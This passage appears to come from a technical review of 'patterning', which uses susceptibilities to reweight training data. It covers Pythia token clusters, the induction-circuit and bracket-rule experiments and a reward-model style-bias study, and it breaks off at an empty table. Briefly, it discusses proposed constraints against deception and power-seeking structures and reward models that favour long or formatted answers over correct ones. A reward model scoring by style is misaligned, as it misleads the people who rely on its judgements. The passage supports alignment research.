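Gordon and colleagues moved to Pythia, a family of publicly available language models. They measured 780,000 tokens in the smallest model, which has 14 million weights, and removed the response common to all heads. They then linked each token to others with similar susceptibilities and found 510 clusters, groups with many links inside and few leading out.

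Many clusters group tokens by function rather than spelling. For example, an asterisk that means multiplication falls into different clusters from one that marks emphasis, while different letters used as variables after a multiplication sign fall into the same cluster. A language model wrote the cluster descriptions, and the researchers reviewed them. In most of the 30 randomly chosen clusters they examined more closely, a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens.

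They also compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to describe the activity inside a model as a combination of a few features from a long list. A cluster had a match if some feature was unusually active across its tokens and mostly inactive on a random selection of other clusters. By this standard, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) had a match. The features came from a Pythia model with 70 million weights, since none were available for the smaller model. The comparison also cannot establish a one-to-one correspondence, because each token belongs to only one cluster but can activate several features.

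Agreement between two methods is some evidence that both detect patterns the models have learned, but weaker evidence that they have found the same internal mechanism. Gordon and colleagues show mathematically that tokens which follow their contexts for similar reasons should have similar susceptibilities, and those reasons are properties of the text. A cluster may therefore show that the model is sensitive to a pattern without showing which computation handles it.

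The clusters also held together when Gordon and colleagues measured the same tokens in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. But when they searched the larger models for clusters from scratch, they found only 241 to 358, although one would expect a larger model to have learned more patterns. They suggest several possible reasons, including that so many weights are hard to sample and that distances become less reliable with more heads.

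### Testing a prediction by retraining

All of these measurements concern a sampled posterior around one trained network. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that this differs from what the network does when training continues. It adds that the method includes no repeated continuations from the same point, so nobody can compare the reported differences with the random variation between runs.

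The physical-data study partly closed the gap between sampling and retraining. In one experiment, Hitchcock and colleagues trained a transformer to generate 16-by-16 grids in which a connected path of filled cells runs from bottom to top. To vary the density of the training grids, they filled each cell with a probability between 0.35 and 0.6, then discarded grids without a path. The susceptibility of the total loss mainly reflected how well the model had adjusted to each density, so they isolated the contribution of critical cells, which must be filled for a path to exist given the cells already generated. This contribution was largest for sparse grids, which suggested that the model would learn to form paths more quickly from them.

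They retrained the model on data weighted towards sparse or dense grids, then gave each retrained model half a grid to complete and measured the height of the tallest connected group. As predicted, the models learned faster when trained on a larger share of sparse grids and more slowly when trained on a larger share of dense ones. Neither the loss at each density nor the size of its gradient had predicted this result. Comparing gradient directions had ranked the densities similarly, though less cleanly, so a simpler method might have led to the same choice of data.

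A second experiment used a transformer that predicts the motion of 64 colliding particles. Hitchcock and colleagues measured how the loss of its attention heads would respond to data with more forceful collisions. The susceptibility was positive early in training, meaning such data would raise the heads' average loss. It turned negative just as the model's errors on colliding particles fell sharply. When they let all the weights vary instead, the susceptibility stayed flat, so detecting the new ability depended on which component they measured. The timing supports the idea that the attention heads handle collisions, but the experiment did not identify the computation inside them.

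Only the grid experiment used a susceptibility to choose new training data. Its observable was the model's loss on grids of a given density, so the retraining tested how fast an ability develops. It did not test whether data can produce a chosen change in a particular component.

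## Computing a change in the data from a wanted change in the network

A response matrix predicts how a network's observables will move when the data changes. To work backwards, a designer first writes the wanted change in the network as a target. The target is a list with one number per observable, giving the desired rise or fall in its posterior average. Solving a linear equation turns the target into a change for each training example, and these changes set the examples' weights in a new training run. Solving the equation is easy, and most of the judgement goes into choosing the target and deciding how large a change to make.

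### Stating the target

A target can only cover things for which there is an observable. In work on language models, the usual observable is the loss of a single component, which Baker and colleagues chose for its link to the component's LLC. Elliott and Murfet add a geometric reason. If an observable has a nonzero slope at the trained weights of a regular model, its susceptibility is roughly the classical influence function, which estimates how much one training example affects a prediction. The component loss has no slope there because the trained weights are at its minimum, so its susceptibility depends on finer features of the loss landscape.

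Component losses suit a designer who already knows what a component does, but targets set in terms of them don't carry over easily to a retrained network, which may use different heads for the same job. The usual estimates also contain an unknown scale factor that differs between components, which researchers remove by dividing each component's susceptibilities by their spread. If a designer then requests equal changes in two heads, they will be equal relative to each head's typical response, but not equal in loss.

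For the bracket-matching task, Wang and Murfet used the LLC of a known solution. The observable is the rise in loss around a network that already implements the solution, and its average, multiplied by nβ, is the estimated LLC. This choice has the clearest link to the theory, because the theory predicts which of two equally accurate solutions training will reach if one's LLC is lowered and the other's is raised. However, the designer needs a network that implements each solution. Wang and Murfet had such networks because other researchers had trained many copies that ended up with different rules. For a large model, designers may have no example of the solution they most want to avoid.

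In their study of reward models, Wang and colleagues used losses on parts of a benchmark. In one part, the better answer is longer or more heavily formatted, and in another it is plainer. A reward model that relies on style has a low loss on the first part and a high loss on the second, so the target is to raise the first loss and lower the second. The designer doesn't need to know which components are responsible for the bias, and can use the same procedure for any bias that a benchmark can measure. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* also uses only losses on chosen datasets.

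Wang and colleagues use the posterior average of these losses instead of the trained network's own loss because they associate bias with how a network computes its scores, and they expect the surrounding loss landscape to reflect this. Their method also needs a derivative with respect to the training distribution, which the average has. However, a benchmark loss usually has a nonzero gradient at the trained weights, so by Elliott and Murfet's argument its response is close to an ordinary influence function, at least in the regular case. Two networks with different circuits could also meet the same benchmark target. The benchmark loss is the easiest to specify of the observables used so far, but it has the weakest connection to internal structure.

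None of these observables measures safety directly. In an appendix on alignment, Wang and Murfet propose constraints that might come closer. Most of them require that the model not respond to a given pattern. For honesty, no component should respond to deception patterns in the data. For robustness, the network's computations should not differ much between two chosen distributions. If power-seeking corresponds to an identifiable structure, a similar constraint might stop that structure from forming. Researchers could also study cases of misalignment, record how the networks' components respond to data, and turn the recurring signs into further constraints. Wang and Murfet describe these as possible future uses, and neither patterning paper tests any of the constraints.

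The honesty constraint restricts susceptibilities, which are the entries of the response matrix, but the method worked out so far changes the averages of observables. To apply the constraint, a designer would need to know how the susceptibilities change with the data. That calculation involves three-way relationships between losses, where the existing one uses pairs, and Wang and Murfet do not carry it out. The constraint may also be the wrong one, because a network that does not respond to deception might be unable to recognise a lie. A filter for fraudulent email, for example, has to respond to deception to catch it.

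Wang and Murfet acknowledge that specifying desirable structures is difficult, but they think it may be more tractable than specifying good behaviour through training data alone. Resolution's founders expect singular learning theory to provide at most the knobs, and Resolution looks to scalable oversight for how to set them. Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, for example by having systems debate each other.

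### Solving for the data

Write Δμ for the list of changes in the observables, Δh for the list of changes in the examples' weights, and X for the response matrix. Leaving aside the constant factor nβ, the relation between them is

Δμ = X Δh

The designer knows Δμ and X and has to find Δh. There is one equation for each observable and one unknown for each training example. With a few observables and tens of thousands of examples, a target that has one solution has infinitely many. The pseudo-inverse, written X†, selects one of them:

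Δh = X† Δμ

Wang and Murfet call this the fundamental equation of patterning. Its solution is the minimum-norm one, which has the smallest possible sum of squared changes. Squaring penalises large changes, so the solution spreads the change over all the useful examples. If two examples have identical effects and their changes must add up to 1, changing each by 0.5 gives a sum of squares of 0.5, while changing only one gives 1. Small changes also suit the method because the linear equation is accurate only near the original data. But the smallest change isn't necessarily the least harmful, because the calculation leaves out every effect that the chosen observables don't measure.

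When no row of the matrix is a combination of the others, the pseudo-inverse is

X† = Xᵀ (X Xᵀ)⁻¹

where Xᵀ is the matrix with its rows and columns exchanged. A small example shows what the formula does. Suppose solutions N and E fit four training examples equally well, and the designer prefers N. The observables are the complexities of the two solutions, and the target is −1 for N and +1 for E.

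| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility of N | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Susceptibility of E | 0 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Computed change in weight | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The last row comes from three steps:

1. Measure the overlap between the rows by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. N with itself gives 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6, E with itself also gives 6, and N with E gives 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 2.
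2. Find multipliers p for N and q for E that produce the target. The equations are 6p + 2q = −1 and 2p + 6q = 1, so p = −0.25 and q = 0.25.
3. Add −0.25 times the N row to 0.25 times the E row. Example 1 gets −0.25 × 2 = −0.5, and example 4 gets 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. Examples 2 and 3 each get 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

Multiplying the matrix by this answer confirms it:

- N: 2 × (−0.5) + (−1) × 0 + (−1) × 0 + 0 × 0.5 = −1
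- E: 0 × (−0.5) + (−1) × 0 + (−1) × 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1

Example 1 loses weight because it makes only N more complex, and example 4 gains weight because it makes only E more complex. More weight on example 2 or 3 would lower both complexities equally, leaving the difference between them the same, so the calculation doesn't change the weight of either example. Changes of −0.5, 0.3, −0.3 and 0.5 would also meet the target, but they would shift weight between examples 2 and 3 for no benefit, and their squares add up to 0.68 instead of 0.5.

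The computed change is a quarter of the difference between the E row and the N row, which Wang and Murfet call the susceptibility gap. They show that the best change is proportional to this gap when the two rows have no overlap and the same sum of squares. For this target, the second condition is enough, as the example shows. A designer can therefore look for training examples with a large gap without computing the full inverse.

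Solutions that respond almost alike are much harder to separate. If the two rows are replaced with (1.1, −1, −1, 0.9) and (0.9, −1, −1, 1.1), the same target requires changes of −5 and 5, because the contrast between the solutions is ten times weaker. In terms of the singular value decomposition, the pseudo-inverse splits the target into the matrix's response patterns and divides each part by that pattern's strength. Weak patterns therefore need large changes in the data. They also magnify errors in the estimated susceptibilities, though regularised inversion can limit this magnification. In the simplest case, the target matches a single pattern and the required change is just the data pattern paired with it. Wang and Murfet used this shortcut for the induction circuit.

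Reweighting cannot reach some targets. If N and E both had the row (2, −1, −1, 0), every change in the weights would move both complexities by the same amount. For a target that lowers one and raises the other by equal amounts, the pseudo-inverse would return no change. For a target of 0 for N and 2 for E, it would return a change that moves both by 1, the closest available result. The set of reachable targets is called the range of the matrix. To reach a target outside it, the designer needs a new kind of example to which N and E respond differently, which adds a column to the matrix.

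The pseudo-inverse returns an answer whether or not the target is reachable, so the designer should multiply that answer by the matrix and compare the result with the target. This check can mislead when the susceptibilities are estimates, because sampling noise makes two identical rows look slightly different. The calculation can then produce a large change in the data based only on that noise.

### Turning the changes into training weights

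In ordinary training, every example has a weight of 1. Let s be the change that the pseudo-inverse gives for an example. Its new weight ρ is

ρ = 1 + α s

where α is the strength of the intervention. Training multiplies each example's loss by its weight. In the four-example case, the weights are:

| Strength α | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 4 |
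| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |

The total stays at 4 because each row of susceptibilities adds up to zero, and so does any combination of the rows. Keeping the total fixed matters because raising every weight by the same factor acts like using a larger dataset, which makes the posterior more concentrated without changing the mixture of examples. Estimated rows don't add up to exactly zero, partly because the sampler computes losses on small batches. In one of the reward-model runs, the average weight was 0.966. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the weighted loss by the sum of the weights.

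Elliott and Murfet point out that the inverse gives the direction of the change in the data but not its strength, which must be chosen separately. To first order, the observables move by αβ times the target, so the strength α means little on its own. Wang and colleagues used strengths of 250 and 350, but β was only about 0.004, so the products were about 1.0 and 1.4. Even so, the predicted shifts were comparable in size to the losses themselves, far beyond the small changes for which the theory holds. The calculation replaces a search over tens of thousands of individual weights, but Wang and colleagues still chose the strengths and targets by trying several combinations, each of which required a full retraining run.

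A strong intervention can push some examples' weights below zero, as happens to example 1 at a strength of 3. A negative weight trains the network to do badly on that example, and because the loss has no upper limit, training could keep increasing it indefinitely. The designer can reduce the strength until every weight is positive, or set negative weights to zero and accept that the result no longer matches the calculation.

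Each training example used by Wang and colleagues is a pair of answers, one that people chose and one that they rejected. This let them take another approach to negative weights, which was to swap the two answers and drop the minus sign. The swap pushes the network in the intended direction but with a different force. If f is the score of the originally chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one, the swap multiplies the intended push by e^f, which is about 7.4 when f is 2 and about 0.14 when f is −2. The push therefore fades once the network prefers the originally rejected answer, whereas a true negative weight would keep pushing. That probably makes training more stable, but the objective no longer matches the equation. Wang and colleagues call the swap a heuristic and say that they are still looking for a principled treatment. The swap is not possible in ordinary text prediction,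 because a word in a document has no opposite to replace it with.

Besides changing the weights, designers can apply the result by describing what the examples with the most extreme scores have in common and generating more examples that fit the description. Wang and Murfet did this with brackets. Generated examples can make a rare pattern much more common, but the outcome then depends on whether the description captures what the network was responding to.

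### One change before training, or adjustment during it

In both patterning papers, the researchers fixed the new data or weights before retraining began. Wang and Murfet call this a one-off intervention. It applies measurements from a finished network to a new one that starts with random weights and lacks the structure that produced them. The responses can change a great deal during training. In the particle experiment, the response to forceful collisions changed sign, so a designer with a fixed target would have increased their share at one stage of training and reduced it at another.

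Online patterning would adjust the data as training proceeds. The designer would measure the responses of the partly trained network, make a small change to the data, continue training, and measure again. Each change could be small enough for the linear equation to remain accurate. Wang and Murfet compare this to the development of an embryo, in which a small chemical change at the right moment can determine what a cell becomes. They see the method's full potential in online control, which they leave to future work.

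Repeated measurement takes a lot of compute. Wang and Murfet count compute in forward passes, each of which runs the network once on one example. Training their small language model took the equivalent of about 15 million passes. Measuring susceptibilities at a single point in training took about 40 million, and the measurements for the induction experiment took about 7.7 billion, roughly 500 times as many as training. They expect this ratio to fall for larger models. Under the usual rules for allocating compute, training compute grows with the square of a model's size, while the compute needed to measure a fixed number of components grows in proportion to its size. A larger model also has more components to measure, but they argue that this number grows more slowly than training compute.

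They also suggest ways to measure less. A second model could learn to predict an example's susceptibilities, so that researchers would measure them for only some of the data. Designers might also intervene only during short critical periods, because once the weights have moved far enough towards the wanted structure, the original data may be enough to finish forming it. Structure in language models seems to develop on a logarithmic time scale, with each stage taking several times as long as the last, so a few well-spaced interventions might be enough.

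## Trying the procedure on small transformers

Wang and Murfet tried patterning on two problems that other researchers had already studied in detail. In a small language model, they strengthened and weakened the induction circuit. On a bracket-matching task, they changed which of two rules a transformer tended to learn. The earlier work supplied ways to check both outcomes without relying on susceptibilities.

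### Strengthening and weakening the induction circuit

The language model is the two-layer transformer that Baker and colleagues measured. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) had followed its training and used changes in the estimated LLC to divide it into five stages. The model first learned which tokens commonly follow each other, and then longer common phrases. Heads that attend to the previous token formed in the third stage, and induction heads formed in the fourth, which ended at step 17,500 of about 50,000. Wang and Murfet could measure any speeding up or delay against this timetable.

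Their target was the second component of the susceptibility matrix, which contrasts repeated phrases with word endings. A token's score on this component therefore determines how its weight should change. Tokens that continue a repeated phrase have strongly negative scores. In one biology abstract, for example, rare technical terms had strongly negative scores only from their second appearance onwards.

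Wang and Murfet used their own rule, rather than the formula, to turn the scores into training weights. Tokens scoring below −2 got a chosen weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, tokens scoring above 0 kept the normal weight of 1, and weights varied linearly between those two scores. With a chosen weight of 4, for example, a token scoring −1 gets a weight of 2.5. The formula would also have changed the weights of tokens with positive scores, so strengthening the circuit would have meant giving word endings less weight. Their rule keeps those tokens at the normal weight, and it does not keep the total weight fixed.

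They trained four models from different random starts for each of the four weights. To save compute, they measured only enough text for about 4,000 training steps and reused it until each model had trained for about 20,000 steps, well past the point where the circuit normally forms. The models with a weight of 1 trained on the same repeated text, so they serve as a baseline that accounts for the repetition.

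To see whether the circuit had formed, Wang and Murfet looked at how the heads distribute their attention. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head as one that makes the correct continuation more likely when a sequence of random tokens repeats. The prefix-matching score measures whether a head looks in the right place to do this. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, give this version of it, for a sequence of s random tokens followed by a second copy without its last token:

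score = 1/(s − 1) × Σ A(s + i, i + 1), for i from 1 to s − 1

Here A(p, q) is the share of a head's attention at position p that goes to position q. In the sequence k m t k m, an ideal induction head attends from the second k to the first m and from the second m to the t, which gives a score of 1.

With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier than in the baseline models and reached higher prefix-matching scores. Scores for previous-token heads showed a similar pattern. The baseline models typically had one induction head, sometimes two, while the models with a weight of 4 often had three.

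The susceptibilities of the retrained models agreed with these scores. With a weight of 0, the heads responded to repeated phrases about a tenth as strongly as in the baseline. With weights of 2 and 4, the response rose notably sooner but ended only slightly higher. The second component's share of the variation is a poorer guide to the circuit's strength. In the first model of each group, it was 0.98% for weight 0, 2.96% for the baseline, 2.88% for weight 2 and 2.16% for weight 4. The low share for weight 0 fits a missing circuit, but the share did not grow as the circuit became stronger.

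Removing the circuit with a weight of 0 also somewhat changed the heads' responses to parts of words, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. With weights of 2 and 4, the responses to other patterns stayed close to the baseline. Wang and Murfet also compared the loss on the original data for one model from each group. The baseline had the lowest loss and the model with a weight of 0 had the highest, which is unsurprising because repeated phrases are common in ordinary text. Extra weight on repeated phrases also raised the loss, even though it produced a stronger circuit. The loss curves mostly separated around the time the circuit normally forms, but with a weight of 4 they separated sooner.

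Part of this result needs no special theory, because training does little to form a circuit that continues repeated phrases if errors on them add nothing to the loss. The experiment is a better test of whether susceptibilities pick out the right tokens, which they did without using a definition of a repeated phrase. People still had to recognise which component corresponded to induction, which they could do because Baker and colleagues had already matched it to a known circuit. The token weights also worked across four random starts, although separately trained copies use different heads for induction. The target is a list of token weights, so it doesn't matter which heads form the circuit.

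### Editing the text by hand

Wang and Murfet ran two further checks on the same language model by editing the training text directly, without inverting anything. They took the idea from the spacing fin, the group of spaces in long runs that Wang and colleagues had found on their maps.

For the first edit, they replaced every run of spaces with a single space, and every run of spaces that led into line breaks with a single line break. After retraining, the tokens that had made up the fin were spread out near one end of the map. The new model had a slightly higher loss than the old one on the original text. On text without the long runs, the two models had nearly the same loss, so the difference seems to come from the runs the new model never trained on.

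With the other edit, Wang and Murfet tried to create a similar structure. They gave each closing curly bracket in the training text a 50% chance of becoming a run of 1 to 50 brackets. The retrained model's map had a new fin, with brackets arranged by how many came before them, and the model's loss on the original text hardly changed. However, they mapped the retrained model on the edited text and the original model on unedited text, which lacks most of these runs. Without a map of the original model on the edited text, it is hard to tell how much of the new fin comes from retraining and how much from the change in text.

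Both edits also changed the models' responses to numbers, which nobody had intended. The checks support an assumption behind patterning, that changing the data visibly changes the susceptibilities. They don't test whether the formula gives the right change, because people chose both edits by looking at a map.

### Two rules for matching brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, built the bracket task around two rules:

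- Equal counts: accept a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
- Correct nesting: accept a string if the counts are equal and, reading from left to right, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

Every training string satisfies both rules or neither, so a network can classify all of them correctly with either rule. Li and colleagues held back the strings on which the rules disagree and used them only for testing.

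| String | Equal counts | Correct nesting | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | accept | accept | training |
| `()))` | reject | reject | training |
| `))((` | accept | reject | held-out test |

They scored the held-out strings by the nesting rule, so a network that checks nesting perfectly has a held-out accuracy of 1, and one that only compares counts has an accuracy of 0.

Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers on strings of up to 40 brackets. They varied the number of layers and attention heads, the random starting weights, the order of the data and the weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights towards zero during training. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training, but their accuracy on held-out strings ranged from 0% to 100%. About a quarter scored exactly 0%, and about a tenth scored at least 90%. Only three rejected every held-out string,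 so most of the networks that learned nesting learned an approximation of it.

No one-layer network learned nesting, while two-layer networks tended towards it. Weight decay pushed two-layer networks towards nesting and one- and three-layer networks towards equal counts. Changing only the starting weights or data order moved some networks' held-out accuracy by more than 0.9. Li and colleagues conclude that the simplest rule depends on the training settings. A dataset that favours nesting in one architecture may therefore not favour it in another.

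### Finding strings that separate the rules

Wang and Murfet wanted to change the balance between the rules using only strings on which the rules agree. They chose 30 of the 270 networks, all with two or three layers, four heads per layer and the same weight decay. They measured how 1,024 randomly chosen training strings would affect each network's LLC. They averaged the results for the three networks with the highest held-out accuracies (0.911 to 0.915) to represent nesting, and for the three with the lowest (0.111, 0.001 and 0.000) to represent equal counts.

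Wang and Murfet ranked the strings by the gap between the two averages, as an approximation to the full pseudo-inverse. Without further use of the formula, they then looked at the strings at each end of the ranking, described what those strings had in common, and wrote programs to generate more of them.

The strings at one end, which Wang and Murfet call "almost nested", were correctly nested except for a trailing pair of closing brackets, as in `(())))`. They had high susceptibilities in the networks that check nesting, so adding more of them should raise the LLC of the nesting solution and push training towards equal counts. The name can mislead, because adding them should make the network less likely to learn the nesting rule.

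The most extreme strings at the other end were correctly nested, but Wang and Murfet could not see a clear pattern in them. They looked instead at the incorrect strings, which were very nearly as extreme and easier to interpret. These had two more brackets of one kind than of the other. If each opening bracket is a step up and each closing bracket a step down, they also spent at least as many steps below the starting level as above it. Wang and Murfet call these strings, such as `))()`, "almost equal" and expected them to raise the LLC of the equal-count solution, which would favour nesting. Both rules reject the almost nested strings and the almost equal ones, so neither type directly contradicts either rule.

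The original training set had 100,000 correct and 100,000 incorrect strings. For the almost nested dataset, Wang and Murfet generated 18,300 strings and used two copies of each to replace 36,600 randomly chosen incorrect strings. For the almost equal dataset, they generated 19,000 strings and added four copies of each. They report removing 67,100 incorrect strings, but four copies of 19,000 come to 76,000, so one of these figures is probably wrong.

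Both are large changes. Among 100,000 random strings, about 500 are almost nested and about 3,700 are almost equal. In the new datasets, almost nested strings make up about 37% of the incorrect strings, and almost equal strings make up more than 70%. The calculation did not indicate what these amounts should be. It also assigns a weight to each string in the existing data, whereas the experiment replaced much of that data with newly generated strings.

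### Results on the bracket task

Wang and Murfet first estimated the LLCs of 15 of the existing three-layer networks on the original data and on both new datasets. They then trained 100 new networks on each dataset, using ten random starts and ten data orders.

| Training data | LLC of networks that compare counts | LLC of networks that check nesting | Mean held-out accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
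| Original | reference | reference | 0.310 |
| Almost nested strings added | hardly changed | rose substantially | 0.004 |
| Almost equal strings added | fell | fell much more | 0.497 |

As Wang and Murfet had predicted, the almost nested data raised the complexity of the nesting solution and left that of the equal-counts solution nearly unchanged, and all 100 retrained networks learned equal counts. On the original data, most networks had learned equal counts, but some had learned nesting.

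Wang and Murfet designed the almost equal data to favour nesting by raising the LLC of the equal-count solution. Instead, the LLC fell for both solutions, but it fell much further for nesting. Because nesting had become simpler, the gap between the two still shifted in its favour, and training moved in the intended direction. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change may have been too large for a theory of small changes.

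The way Wang and Murfet chose the strings may also have contributed. Ranking strings by gap does not determine whether either LLC rises or falls. Suppose one string lowers the nesting LLC by 3 and the equal-count LLC by 1, while another leaves the nesting LLC unchanged and raises the equal-count LLC by 2. Both have a gap of 2. The new dataset also lost most of its ordinary incorrect strings, and they did not separately test the effect of removing those strings.

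The shift towards nesting was also weaker than the shift away from it. Mean held-out accuracy fell by 0.306 with the almost nested data, which nearly eliminated the rule, and rose by 0.187 with the almost equal data, about a quarter of the way from 0.310 to 1. Wang and Murfet attribute the difference to how rare each kind of string was originally, since adding more of a kind has a larger effect when it was scarce. The new datasets made almost nested strings about 70 times as common among the incorrect strings, and almost equal strings about 20 times as common. Even with the improved data, a designer who wanted nesting and trained a single network could easily have got one that mostly compared counts.

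### Telling the solutions apart

Wang and Murfet relied on the held-out strings to identify which networks checked nesting. A designer without such strings would need another way to tell which rule each network had learned.

Li and colleagues tried to predict how a network would treat unfamiliar strings using only how it processes familiar ones. They looked for attention heads that distinguish positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones from other positions. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head had a held-out accuracy above 0.5. The method missed about a third of the networks above that level, which had no such head. Wang and Murfet did not try to sort their networks this way, but doing so would have let interpretability supply what patterning needed.

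The same heads show why a designer should be careful about targeting individual components. When Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention evenly, networks with one type of head became worse at rejecting badly nested strings, while networks with another type became better. The first type seemed to support the nesting rule, while the second was just as strongly associated with the rule but interfered with it. A designer who strengthened every head associated with nesting could therefore have weakened the rule. Wang and Murfet avoided this problem by targeting the complexity of whole solutions.

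### Cost and simpler alternatives

The induction measurements took 7.7 billion forward passes, while training the model took 15 million. The sampling procedure explains most of this gap. With 16 heads, four chains per head and 300 draws per chain, each passage of text needs 19,200 forward passes, so 7.7 billion cover about 400,000 passages. This was enough text for only 4,000 training steps. Measuring enough for all 50,000 would have taken about twelve times as many forward passes.

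Wang and Murfet don't report the total number of passes for the bracket task. They measured 1,024 strings in 30 networks, with four chains of 5,000 draws for each network. If they ran every string at every draw, they made about 600 million passes across all the networks, while training one network takes a million strings. They could have produced more data without repeating the measurements, because a program that generates strings from a description takes very little compute to run.

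Because the procedure takes so much compute, it matters whether a simpler method would have worked as well. Wang and Murfet did not compare it with a simple heuristic in either experiment, although Wang and colleagues did include one in their later study of reward models. For the induction circuit, an obvious candidate is to search directly for repeated phrases and change their weight, which doesn't require susceptibilities.

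Şahin and colleagues independently tried something close to this in a language model with a billion weights. Whenever a pair of tokens had appeared earlier in a passage, they left the second token of the repeated pair out of the training loss, which excluded 31.7% of the tokens. In an ordinary model, 12 of the 128 attention heads scored above 0.8 on prefix matching, but in the altered model only one did.

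They also tested how well the models could continue a repeated sequence of random tokens. After 5,000 training steps, the ordinary model was right 93.7% of the time and the altered model 13.3%. A control model, for which they left out the same number of tokens at random, was right 93.5% of the time. The altered model's low accuracy therefore came from which tokens they left out, and a simple rule was enough to choose them.

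Wang and Murfet argue that simple filtering may fail to remove a pattern because the pattern can appear in many kinds of example. Şahin and colleagues' results give this some support. Their model could still learn copying from near-repetitions, such as "National" with and without a space before it, so they tried a stricter rule that also left out tokens similar to earlier ones. By the end of training, the stricter rule had reduced accuracy on repeated random tokens by 89% relative to the ordinary model, compared with 66% for the original rule. But the stricter rule removed more than half of all tokens from the loss, and the model did worse on some other tasks. Susceptibilities might allow a more precise selection, but nobody has compared the two methods on the same model.

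Şahin and colleagues also found that weakening a circuit need not remove the abilities people associate with it. Olsson and colleagues had proposed that induction heads play a major part in learning from examples in a prompt. Şahin and colleagues tested this with 34 tasks whose answers the model could not work out by copying, such as naming a country's capital after seeing other countries paired with theirs. The altered model averaged 19.5%, close to the ordinary model's 20.6%. When the right answer never appeared among the examples, the altered model scored higher than the ordinary one, 22.1% to 15.1%. A designer who suppresses a circuit to remove an ability therefore needs to test for that ability separately.

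For the bracket task, a fair comparison would replace the same number of incorrect strings with another unusual kind, or with strings that a person expected to help. Without that comparison, the experiment cannot show how much the susceptibilities contributed beyond making the data less typical. The direction of the result for almost nested strings still suggests that the susceptibilities contributed something, because someone who wanted a network to learn nesting might add such strings to teach it to be strict, and in this experiment that would have almost eliminated the rule.

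## Applying the procedure to a nine-billion-parameter reward model

Reward models tend to give higher scores to long and heavily formatted answers, whether or not the content is better, and developers already spend money to correct this bias. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues tried to reduce it with patterning in a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google. They regard style as a litmus test for alignment, because anyone who cannot control such a trivial aspect of a model's behaviour has little reason to expect to control the consequential ones.

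### Reward models and style bias

A reward model supplies the scores in RLHF and can also pick the best of several answers. It learns from pairs of chosen and rejected answers to the same prompt. If the chosen answer scores f points more than the rejected one, the model assigns that choice a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−f)), and the loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. A lead of 2 points means a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13. If the rejected answer leads by 2 points, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13.

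Part of the bias comes from the data. According to figures that Wang and colleagues cite, the chosen answer is the longer one in 56 to 63% of pairs in open preference datasets, and reward models amplify this mild imbalance. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which mentions quantum superposition, scored 4.48. A version that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement" scored 4.47. The wrong version scored 4.66 when it also had an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics.

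Attempts to remove this bias can overshoot. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, using short and long versions of the correct answers. An older model favoured the long versions. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove that preference, penalised long answers and sometimes ranked a correct one below a shorter wrong one.

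Liu and colleagues designed their benchmark, RM-Bench, to separate style from substance. It has 1,327 prompts about chat, code, maths and safety, each with a correct and a wrong answer. Both answers come in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold type. Pairing every correct version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three groups:

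- Easy: the correct answer has the more elaborate style.
- Normal: both answers have the same style.
- Hard: the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

A large gap between Easy and Hard is therefore a sign of style bias. Random guessing would score 50%.

The safety prompts consist of 284 harmful requests and 157 that only sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct answer is a refusal for the harmful requests and a helpful reply for the others.

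### From the benchmark to new training weights

Wang and colleagues first trained an ordinary reward model on Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2, a public collection of 77,012 pairs. They left 2,504 pairs out of the analysis because truncation had removed both answers. For the other 74,508, they estimated susceptibilities from four chains of 100 draws, with the average losses on Easy, Normal and Hard as the observables. This gave a response matrix with one row for each observable and one column for each pair.

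The researchers' main target was (2, −1, −2), in the order Easy, Normal, Hard. They wanted a higher loss on Easy because some of the model's success there comes from style, and a model that stops using style has to lose that part. At a strength of 250, the weights averaged close to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.56. About 5.3% of the pairs, or 3,900, got negative weights, so the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs. They then trained five reward models from Gemma 2 9B on the reweighted data, each with a different random seed, and compared them with five trained on the original data.

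Pairs in which the chosen answer was much longer than the rejected one tended to lose weight. A pair's weight had a correlation of −0.23 with the difference in word count, so length accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the weights, and weights based on length alone gave much worse results. The weights also correlated weakly with lists and headings, but this second correlation almost disappeared among pairs of similar length. Wang and colleagues conclude that the target did not produce a separate correction for formatting, although RM-Bench varies both length and formatting.

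### What the debiasing cost

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five seeds. RewardBench 2 is another benchmark for reward models, with its own prompts and answers.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
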